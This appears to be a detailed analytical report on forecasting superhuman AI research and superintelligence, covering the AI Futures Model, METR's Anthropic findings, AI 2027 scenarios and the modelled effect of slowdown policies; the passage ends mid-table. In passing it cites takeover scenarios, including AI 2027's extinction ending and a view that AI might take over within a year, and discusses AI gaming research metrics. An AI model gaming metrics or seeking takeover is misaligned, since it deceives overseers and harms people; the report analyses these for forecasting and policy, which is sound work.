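| Method | What the forecasters extend or assume | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
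| Uplift per ECI point | How much each extra point of capability adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AIFM | Simulations that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model (AIFM). It assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, without accelerating further, until its research taste is good enough for SAR. The two dates, November 2026 and July 2027, differ in whether the forecasters include uncertainty about the parameters. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain about 19 points between those dates. At the old rate,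 the same gain would take until early 2028.

This method therefore forecasts an earlier SAR as long as the faster pace continues, even if AI did not cause the acceleration. That is an advantage because, as 凤凰网 notes, there is much more public evidence for the faster rise in scores than for AI's contribution to it.

Extrapolating staff-reported uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think this date could be too early or too late. Staff may exaggerate their uplift, but an exponential curve may be too cautious, and the method omits the speedup from further automation. The automation-levels method also omits this speedup. It extends Anthropic's graph of how the percentage of research and development tasks at various levels of automation had changed.

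The method based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how much each index point multiplies labour uplift. If a company's models gain 29 points in a year while uplift rises from 2 to 10, each point multiplies uplift by about 1.057. If uplift rises from 1 to 10 instead, the factor is about 1.083. The forecasters infer that this factor has been growing, and they extend its growth in a straight line. Using the uplift that staff report, they get December 2027. If they assume that AI automated nothing important until 12 months ago, the whole rise has to fit into the past year, so the line is steeper and the date moves to July 2027.

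Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software intelligence explosion occurs. SAR has to come before superintelligence, so in that case SAR would arrive in 2027. Because the model assumes the explosion, its date is not evidence that one will occur.

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence. The staff reports, the automation graph and METR's measurements all come from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overrate their own models, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. The forecasters also used the filtered AIFM to judge which parameter settings were plausible in the research-taste method, so those two methods are not independent checks on each other.

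### Why the filtered model gave February 2027

For the filtered forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing AIFM and its parameter ranges, and selected the runs in which AI's effect on the pace of progress matched the estimate from METR's report. They then used only those runs to forecast the date of SAR. Filtering changes the mix of parameter values without anyone choosing new ones. For example, if AI's research taste improves quickly in most of the selected runs, fast improvement becomes more common in the forecast than in the original ranges.

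In the median surviving run, SAR arrives in February 2027, five months before the earlier of the two research-taste dates. This is partly because the surviving runs usually start with better research taste. In the median case, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. The surviving runs also include the effect of further automation, so progress keeps accelerating after November.

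Researchers can test the starting level. The early P-Zero Research results that Halstead cited in August fit the surviving runs, but results on open-ended research questions would be a better test.

The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. Although this was evidence of a speedup, it moved the SAR forecast later. The first filter fixes only the level in November, and most runs that passed it had climbed faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x would require.

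One run rises from 1.1x the historical pace in May to 1.7x in November. Its extra speed grows sevenfold, from 0.1 to 0.7, so it doubles about every two months. In a run that starts from 1.2x and also reaches 1.7x, the extra speed grows only 3.5-fold and doubles every 3.3 months. If each run continued at its own rate, the first would reach 5x after another five months and the second after another eight.

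A small error in the May figure therefore has a large effect on the forecast. If the true speedup in May was 1.3x, the extra speed has been doubling only every 4.9 months.

### What the surviving runs have in common

Filtering is most reliable when many of the model's runs land near the measurement. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7x. If one in ten of those also matched the May figure, fewer than 40 would remain, and the earliest tenth of the forecast would consist of about four runs.

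More computing time would produce more surviving runs, but they would still come from the edges of the parameter ranges. Forecasters usually think hardest about the middle of a range and choose the tails for convenience. The tails have little effect on an unfiltered median but almost entirely determine a forecast filtered on a rare outcome.

The greater danger is that a run can match the measurement for the wrong reason. Suppose, as Tadepalli expects, that extra compute for experiments contributed roughly as much to Anthropic's acceleration as AI uplift did. The AIFM takes compute as given, so if its input series is too low, a run can reach 1.7x only if its AI is unusually good at research. That run passes the filter, but its AI has more research taste than any real system has, so it will put SAR too early. A second measurement would not necessarily remove such runs, because the same excess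 taste could let them match both measurements.

A filter set at 1.7x also treats the estimate as exact, although METR's range for overall progress runs from 1.3x to 3x. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, the speedup due to AI would be between 1.24x and 2.6x. A more cautious method would keep every run and weight it by how probable METR's finding would be if that run were true.

### How far should a surprising result move a forecast?

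Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to revise a probability. They multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. A prior probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. If METR's finding was 5 times as likely with such fast acceleration as without it, the odds become 5 to 24, a probability of 17%. If it was 20 times as likely, they become 20 to 24, or 45%.

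The table extends this illustration to SAR, assuming a 90% chance that SAR arrives before 2028 if the fast acceleration is real and a 20% chance if it is not. All the inputs except the 4% are invented.

| Strength of the evidence | Chance that the fast acceleration is real | Chance of SAR before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 4% | 23% |
| 5 times likelier | 17% | 32% |
| 20 times likelier | 45% | 52% |
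| Treated as certain, as in a filter | 100% | 90% |

To raise the 4% probability to even 95%, the finding would have to be 456 times more likely with fast acceleration than without it. METR's evidence seems unlikely to be that strong. The finding would be very surprising if nothing had changed at Anthropic, but much less surprising if AI's true effect were 1.4x or if a new training method had caused most of the rise. Outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence, so they should probably use a lower likelihood ratio than METR's staff.

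A prior of 4% is too low, though, for anyone who doubts the model. Suppose a forecaster thought in August that the AIFM had an 80% chance of being roughly right, and that a 1.7-fold speedup had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. The prior is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 11%, and the same two likelihood ratios raise it to 39% and 72%.

If this forecaster later learned for certain that the speedup was real, their probability that the AIFM was roughly right would fall from 80% to 29%. A filtered forecast uses the model's equations to project from November 2026 to SAR, just when the measurement has given the forecaster the most reason to distrust them.

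### Where the model may have gone wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the parameters and the equations. They called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates for the error concerns coding when AI is close to the Automated Coder (AC).

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous models had, in significant part because it now expected smaller speedups before then. METR's estimate suggests that those early speedups are large after all. The December model may have overcorrected, but it also fixed real mistakes, so returning to the April 2025 equations would not solve the problem.

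In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) looks for the error by dividing the feedback loop into three links. A higher ECI score gives a company more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI score again. Since progress has sped up, at least one link must be stronger than Davidson had believed.

Davidson revises the first link most, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a large rise in labour. The second link changes only a little. A roughly twofold speedup from labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back, but the shortage could still take effect later. Algorithmic progress might also slow if companies could not keep increasing the scale of training. The third link seems somewhat stronger, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time. Davidson argues that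 anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should revise the third link more, since something has to explain the faster progress.

This leads Davidson to update strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. The filtered AIFM cannot separate the two questions as cleanly, because a parameter that helps a run reach 1.7x by November 2026 may also speed up takeoff. Selecting runs that reach 1.7x can therefore also favour faster takeoffs.

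In the November revision, all six authors expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The six authors' estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. METR's report was the largest single influence on these forecasts.

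The forecast for TED-AI has weaker support. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, but Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines mostly dispute the step after that, because they expect things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, to hold AI up. The AIFM treats TED-AI as a further milestone of AI research, so evidence of faster research automatically moves its forecast date earlier. Someone who expected progress to stall between SAR and TED-AI has no new reason to think otherwise.

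### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra reached a similarly early date without the AIFM. If AI already lets researchers do in a month what used to take a year, better AI should shorten that time again. Naively extrapolating this compounding gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's, shows how compounding can produce such a date. Suppose AI now progresses twice as fast as it used to, and the pace doubles each time AI makes what used to be a year's progress. The first such advance takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on. The total stays under 12 months, however many advances superintelligence requires.

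| Growth in pace after each old year's worth of progress | Time for three old years' worth | Time for six |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10.5 months | 11.8 months |
| 1.5x | 12.7 months | 16.4 months |
| 1.2x | 15.2 months | 23.9 months |
| None | 18 months | 36 months |

If superintelligence is three years of progress away at the old pace, compounding matters fairly little, because a single doubling of the pace accounts for most of the reduction in the wait. If it is six years away at the old pace, the wait ranges from one year to three, depending on the growth factor. The two figures in the filtered AIFM, 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, imply a factor of roughly 1.6. That estimate depends on two uncertain points and assumes that the speedup keeps growing by the same factor. Cotra's own argument about diminishing returns is a reason to doubt that assumption, since AI's contribution has to keep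 rising just to maintain a faster pace.

### Do people update in only one direction?

Tadepalli disputed the size of the uplift, and also wrote that people were updating too quickly and that their updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". Tadepalli notes that people posted about feeling physically ill after the report came out. According to 凤凰网, Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

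Evidence from the same weeks pointed the other way. Tadepalli treats OpenAI's survey and Google DeepMind's return to the frontier as evidence against a very large AI uplift. Naam compared the 80% time horizons implied by *AI 2027* with those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work, and found that the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly from June to October than the scenario would predict. Yet the AI Futures Project had just found that the real world was five months ahead of the scenario. When its forecasters used a model to reproduce the scenario's path, the speedup from AI did not reach 1.7x until about April 2027.

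Bayes' rule applies to this evidence too. If DeepMind's recovery was half as likely under fast AI-driven acceleration as without it, the illustrative 17% above falls to 9% and the 45% falls to 29%. A forecaster who raises their estimate after METR's report but leaves out the later evidence will end up with an estimate that is too high, even if the first revision was correct.

Four days before Tadepalli's post, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, offered a different explanation for the one-sided reaction. In his view, many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, so METR's finding should have been less of a shock. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives this some support. Over the previous 18 months, most groups of forecasters had expected slower progress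 than occurred, and those who were slightly too optimistic were mainly the leaders of AI companies. If forecasts have lagged behind events, most corrections should go in the same direction.

This supports the direction of the updates better than their size. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Other reactions varied widely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030.

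The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions, as its December 2025 model pushed them back by years. But a forecaster's past revisions cannot show whether this one was the right size. Forecasters could make that easier to judge by publishing, before METR's next assessment, how much each possible result would change their forecasts. Anyone who brings SAR forward by a year on a finding of 2x should be able to say how far a finding of 1.1x would have pushed it back.

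## How do parameter estimates become scenarios and tests of policy?

A simulation gives thousands of possible dates for a milestone. A government preparing for it also needs to know what might happen before then and how much its policies could affect events. Forecasters write scenarios to describe what might happen. To estimate a policy's effect, they change one of the model's inputs and run it again.

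### How AI 2027 got its dates

To turn a distribution into a scenario, a writer has to choose one value for each quantity the model leaves uncertain and invent everything the model leaves out. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period in turn, without aiming for a particular ending. This led to the "race" ending, and they then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about AI development, and on comments from more than 100 people.

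The website presents five research supplements alongside the scenario. Kokotajlo has since explained that the team worked on thescenario and the supplements in parallel for months, editing both throughout, though many readers had assumed that the scenario was derived from the supplements. Some supplements shaped the scenario much more than others.

| Supplement | How the team used it |
|---|---|
| Compute | Put its results directly into the story |
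| Timelines | Mostly checked that 2027 was plausible |
| Takeoff | Chose the milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each |
| AI goals | Decided what the AIs ultimately want |
| Security | Confirmed that the theft of an AI model was likely, and planned the cyberattacks |

The compute forecast is the clearest example of a model determining what happens in a given month of the scenario. In late 2025, the fictional company OpenBrain is building data centres for Agent-1, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 200 times as much as GPT-4.

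The year 2027 is less closely tied to the published timelines model. Kokotajlo first settled on it because of a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model and arguments about training AI agents. The team would have rewritten the story if the finished model, which came later, had made 2027 look implausible, but it didn't. For takeoff, the team's practice scenario used a simplified version of Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland no longer remember how much their own takeoff model changed the pace of the final story.

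Criticism of the models therefore counts only partly against the scenario. titotal's critique showed that the assumed growth curve largely determined the timelines model's dates. That removes one check on the year 2027 but leaves the team's other reasons for choosing it. It also means the model supports the scenario less than a reader might infer from seeing them published together.

### What one path leaves out

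A scenario written one period at a time may not be the most likely one overall, even if the writer chooses the most likely next step every time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government regulates AI companies lightly and a 40% chance that it takes them over. Light regulation could lead to three equally likely outcomes, each with a 20% chance overall. A takeover has a 90% chance of leading to one particular outcome, so that path has a 36% chance overall. A writer who always picks the more likely step chooses light regulation and ends up with a scenario that has a 20% chance instead of the one that has a 36% chance.

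A single path also hides how uncertain each part is. Readers of *AI 2027* see one length of takeoff, whereas takeoffs in the simulations range from months to many years. Readers also cannot easily tell which details are based on forecasts. Agent-1's training compute comes from a projection of chip supply, but the exact wording of a White House conversation had to be invented.

Writers of a concrete story have to work out how events affect one another. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that abstract plans for managing AI are hard to assess because nobody has played them through, so contradictions can stay hidden. A story with dates is also easy to compare with real events. Jurkovic (2026) reports in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that Greenblatt matched the speedup METR found in autumn 2026 to around March 2027 in the scenario. That comparison takes one sentence, but the AI Futures Project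 needed a new set of filtered simulations to compare the same finding with a distribution.

### When readers take the story for the forecast

*AI 2027* reached people who would probably never have read a technical forecast. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The drawback became clear in January 2026, when newspapers covered the project's new model. Kokotajlo had revised his forecast of when AI could code autonomously, but the Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI kills everyone in only one of the scenario's two endings, and the article says that the new forecast has no date for this. It also mentions that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected later dates. Readers who saw only the headline would have thought that he had pushed back a predicted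 date for humanity's destruction by several years.

The article also quoted an earlier X post in which Kokotajlo wrote that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a clarification of how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". The headlines had appeared even though the team added a note to the scenario's front page in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was the most likely year and that their medians were later.

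Readers understandably treated *AI 2027* as a prediction, and the press was not solely responsible. The team put a year in the title, called the story their best guess and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. The introduction to *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, states that in *AI 2027* "we predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

### Scenarios built from combinations

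Other groups avoid the problem by publishing several scenarios at once. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, developed *Advanced AI Possible Futures* this way between August 2024 and April 2025. It used morphological analysis, which lists the main uncertainties and works through their combinations. The UK government used the same method for its AI scenarios for 2030.

CFG began with 25 candidate parameters that could change important decisions about AI. It then removed those that mostly act through others, such as a shortage of chips, and those that mostly follow from others, such as job losses. Nine remained:

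- AI agents that can reliably do common office tasks
- AI that can speed up AI research at least threefold
- guardrails good enough to prevent large-scale misuse
- an alignment method that still works when people can no longer judge the AI's output
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- one developer at least a year ahead of all others
- powerful models whose weights anyone can download
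- large rival government projects in the United States and China
- a binding international agreement that restricts AI development

Unlike the AIFM's parameters, CFG's nine parameters are yes-or-no statements about the world, so they have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. This keeps the number of cases manageable but loses information. For example, METR's finding about Anthropic moved some forecasts by years, but a twofold speedup still counts as a "no" on CFG's list.

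CFG then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed that the two governments would not start an arms race unless AI could automate AI research, which alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG also ruled out a narrow American lead over China together with a clear front-runner, unless there was an international agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American. But both conditions would hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead, so CFG implicitly assumed that China does not take the lead.

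Researchers at CFG sorted the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and wrote each storyline year by year. They revised the drafts with 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The scenarios fall into five groups: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. The number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is either. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The fact that most of the scenarios with open models go badly therefore reflects CFG's selection.

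*AI 2027* forecast compute and then put the results into its story, whereas CFG wrote its stories first and then chose numbers to describe them. In CFG's scenarios, the compute used for the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows over time in all five groups. Even without that slowdown, five years at these rates would multiply compute by 98 to 525.

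All five rates are below the fivefold growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. CFG's fastest scenario, Take-off, also has AI scoring 1.21 on RE-Bench at the end of 2025, which was only the median forecast at the time on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. A set of scenarios can seem to cover the whole range of outcomes but sit towards one end of it, and this is hard to notice when the scenarios don't have probabilities.

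A set of scenarios like CFG's is most useful for checking whether a policy works under different conditions. A law that works in Plateau but fails in Arms Race needs a backup. But a government cannot decide whether to pass an expensive law that helps only in Take-off without some idea of how likely Take-off is.

### Changing one input

A modeller can test a policy more directly by running the same equations twice, once with the usual inputs and once with the inputs the policy would produce, and comparing the dates. The modeller can repeat this for every set of parameter draws. Without the policy, one draw might put a milestone in June 2027 and another in March 2029, but the policy might delay it by two days in both cases. An estimated delay can therefore be much more precise than the forecast it comes from, provided the model correctly represents the part of AI development that the policy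 acts on.

In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), for example, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because developers with less compute also discover algorithms more slowly. If horizons would otherwise double every four months, they would double every eight, and growing from 40 hours to 2,000 would take 45 months instead of 23.

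That result depends on whether the model allows a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues use a model that rules one out, while the AIFM allows one. If software progress can accelerate by itself, slower growth in compute causes a shorter delay than their model implies, and their model can't be used to estimate how much shorter.

### Why a six-week delay came to two or three days

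On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

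The next day, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported a modelled median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

The effect is small mainly because Anthropic kept doing research. The AIFM simulates training runs, so a late run delays the AI the company can use. But the company loses only what the new model would have added during those six weeks. Its researchers still have the existing models and can keep looking for better algorithms. The January run can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have.

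A rough calculation, which is not Lifland's, shows how this leads to a delay of days. Suppose the new model would make AI progress 5% faster than the old one does. The company works at the old pace for 42 days, and once it has the new model, it needs two more days to reach the point it would have reached in those 42 days with the new model.

| How much the new model speeds up progress | Delay from getting it six weeks late |
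|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days |
| 8% | 3 days |
| 20% | 7 days |
| 50% | 14 days |

The November revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts can be used to check the first column. In the filtered simulations, AI's effect on the pace of progress rose from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November. At that rate, AI that is six weeks newer makes progress about 8% faster, which gives three days.

This check assumes that AI improves smoothly, which is reasonable if companies can get most of their gains by continuing to train existing models. But a new pretraining run sometimes brings a jump, as Claude Mythos did. If the next one would have made progress 20% faster, the same delay sets progress back a week. Researchers may also learn things from large runs that they cannot learn from small experiments, which would fit the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that many algorithmic gains appear only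 at scale.

The estimate also depends on later runs staying on schedule. If each of the next four pretraining runs started six weeks later than planned, Anthropic would be set back four times, and each slower generation of AI would delay the next. If Anthropic had stopped its research too, its milestones could have slipped by nearly the full six weeks. If a competitor was going to reach the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay would not change when those capabilities first appeared.

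Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measured different things. A rival might release its next model six weeks before Anthropic does, which matters a great deal to customers and investors. Anthropic also wanted the time to improve its security and the alignment of its next model, and a forecasting model that produces only dates does not account for those improvements. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would also reduce research labour, which the two-to-three-day figure for the pretraining delay does not cover.

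### Policies that keep acting

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model for its own AI research. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland modelled both, assuming that the wait applied to every small improvement in a model and that the policy stayed in force throughout takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

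| Policy | Source | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | SAR | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | TED-AI | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | SAR | about 2 months |
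| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days, while each day of the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by about an hour and a half. The difference arises because the wait repeats with every model. Under a 60-day rule, the company always does its research with AI that is at least 60 days old, so each new model arrives late and its use in developing the next one starts late too. Gould and Bostock still consider four months a short delay. They say it is short because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest.

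Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting a different input, compute, by capping the share a company can use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, so the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of its former research compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for experiment compute, software would then improve about half as fast.

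A cap on R&D compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment matters most once AI does much of the research. Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean (posting on LessWrong as elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favour caps in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, but would ideally combine the two.

A policy can also reduce risk without changing any date, and measuring only delay would miss that benefit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change capability dates, but it cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline case, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These percentages are much more speculative than a delay calculated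 from the AIFM, because Gan assumed the starting risks and nobody has measured how much a given amount of compute improves safety.

### AI 2040 as a policy test in story form

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) combines a scenario with a policy test, and is explicitly a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

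The story's forecast is that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal, so the plan delays it by ten years. The supplements include a takeoff forecast and a projection of compute under the plan. Four months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Jurkovic thought the median date for superintelligence without any slowdown might be early 2028. That earlier date would make the plan more valuable if it works, because the delay would be twelve years, but it would leave two years less to negotiate the deal.

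Parameters also affect whether the deal could last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would benefit from better algorithms. Once software is 67 times as efficient, the hidden chips can do as much as all existing chips could when the deal began. At Kwa's rate of 5x a year, that takes about two and a half years. At the ends of Ho's range, 2x and 50x a year, it takes six years or thirteen months. The plan therefore has to slow algorithmic progress as well as track chips. It also makes all research public to build trust, which would give a secret project every published improvement.

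## What do the models leave out?

The modelled delays to superintelligence assume that an AI able to do all AI research soon becomes better than experts in every other field. Nobody can test that assumption yet, and it is one of several simplifications that could make the forecasts wrong by years. Most of the omissions make the forecasts too early. The main exception is leaving out automated chip production, which makes them too late.

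### From AI research to every other field

The AI Futures Model (AIFM) tracks skill at AI research and has no separate equations for law, medicine or engineering. It uses a single parameter to get from Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The parameter sets how far a TED-AI's research ability must exceed the best human researcher's, measured in multiples of the gap between a median researcher and a top one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this translation from research skill to general ability "very rough". Kwa listed the parameter among those that can lengthen the time from Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

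The gap between a median researcher and one at the 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed that AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At that rate, AI would take about one such year to close a gap of that size. Once AI has made research ten times as fast, closing one gap would take about five weeks, and closing five would take about six months.

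A bottleneck outside AI research would not shrink in this way. If an AI can learn a job only by seeing how decisions turn out over a year, collecting those outcomes takes a year, however fast AI research has become. Tadepalli pointed out that METR's findings do not cover this step. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks with no clear measure of success will hold AI back, but has not yet taken a firm position.

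The usual defence, which Mowshowitz puts briefly, is that a company with an SAR will use it to build better AI and so will quickly get TED-AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a fuller version in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), arguing that learning algorithms are general. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields. Patel accepts that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor, but it does nearly everything better than GPT-3. If automated research made that much progress in one year, AI would probably improve even at jobs that nobody had targeted.

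Cindy Wu objected on X that researchers first need a measure of success that AI cannot game, and that finding such measures is most of the work. Patel replies that good general measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also points to his study with Han, in which training data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field.

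The study supports this last point only weakly, because it covered public text datasets for pretraining. It can't show whether better filtering would supply what a negotiator or a factory manager learns from results that nobody wrote down.

A stronger defence is that AI could manage with much less data if it learned as efficiently as people, who become competent lawyers after a few years of practice without seeing millions of cases. The definition of TED-AI already allows three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether automated research soon produces more efficient ways for AI to learn. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and learning on the job as the two most plausible limitations of current AI. He thought AI companies might be able to automate research without solving either, and that the faster research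 would then solve both.

Forecasters' probabilities differ less than the tone of this debate suggests. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Both consider this gap fairly small, though Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

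### If hard-to-check judgement improves slowly

Ron Bodkin has estimated how a similar bottleneck inside AI research would change the dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's November model, with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and divides each research advance into three steps. First, the company tries ideas in small experiments. It then runs the best one at full scale, where only part of the gain survives. Bodkin calls that share transfer. Finally, the gain on the company's metrics has to make the AI better at real work, and he uses validity to mean how well it does so.

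Suppose an idea improves a small model by 10%, 60% of the gain survives at full scale, and half of what survives is real. If these shares multiply, the company gets a real improvement of 3%. An AI with perfect judgement about which gains transfer to full scale would raise that to 5%, the maximum as long as only half of the surviving gain is real.

AI can practise predicting transfer, because each full-scale run shows clearly whether the prediction was right. Validity is harder to learn, since researchers have to try the AI in real applications and notice when it has gamed the metric. Bodkin keeps the AI Futures Project's rate of improvement for transfer, 3 standard deviations a year, but assumes only 0.5 standard deviations a year for validity.

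| Yearly improvement in validity, at the 2025 pace | Date of TED-AI | Wait from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 | 7 months |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 | 27 months |

Validity improves at a sixth of the speed, but the wait grows less than fourfold. Other parts of the research keep accelerating, so each calendar year the company makes as much progress as it would in several years at the 2025 pace.

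Bodkin's 0.5 is an assumption, and the evidence for 3 is weaker than it looks. The AIFM's builders based their first estimate of how fast research taste improves on data about how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various metrics. Those data exist only for skills that can be scored, so the estimate could easily be too high for other skills. METR found that AI-designed evaluations were not useful, which suggests that AI is behind on hard-to-check judgement, but a single test cannot show how fast it is catching up.

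Slow validity would probably delay SAR too, because an SAR has to judge research directions as well as the best human scientists do. It therefore challenges the November forecasts more broadly than Tadepalli's objection, which accepts for the sake of argument that AI may soon automate AI research. The two delays could also add up. Bodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that, in most fields outside coding, companies will get the data they need for superintelligence only by deploying AI throughout the economy. The 20-month difference includes only the delay from slower judgement, not that wait.

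### Waiting for data, experiments and trust

A lack of data can also slow AI research itself, which is one reason Lifland's forecasts were later than the model's. But this constraint could ease, since companies with millions of AI agents at work can learn from all of them. Kokotajlo thought this might make up for AI's inefficient learning.

A research team may need the result of one experiment before it can design the next, and neither extra researchers nor extra chips remove that wait. The AIFM treats compute for experiments as the main constraint, and Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he wanted to think more about these serial delays. The August 2026 version began simulating one of them, the time that training runs take.

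Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a tenth of the time that progress used to take went to steps that nobody can shorten.

| Speed of progress without fixed delays | Speed with fixed delays |
|---|---|
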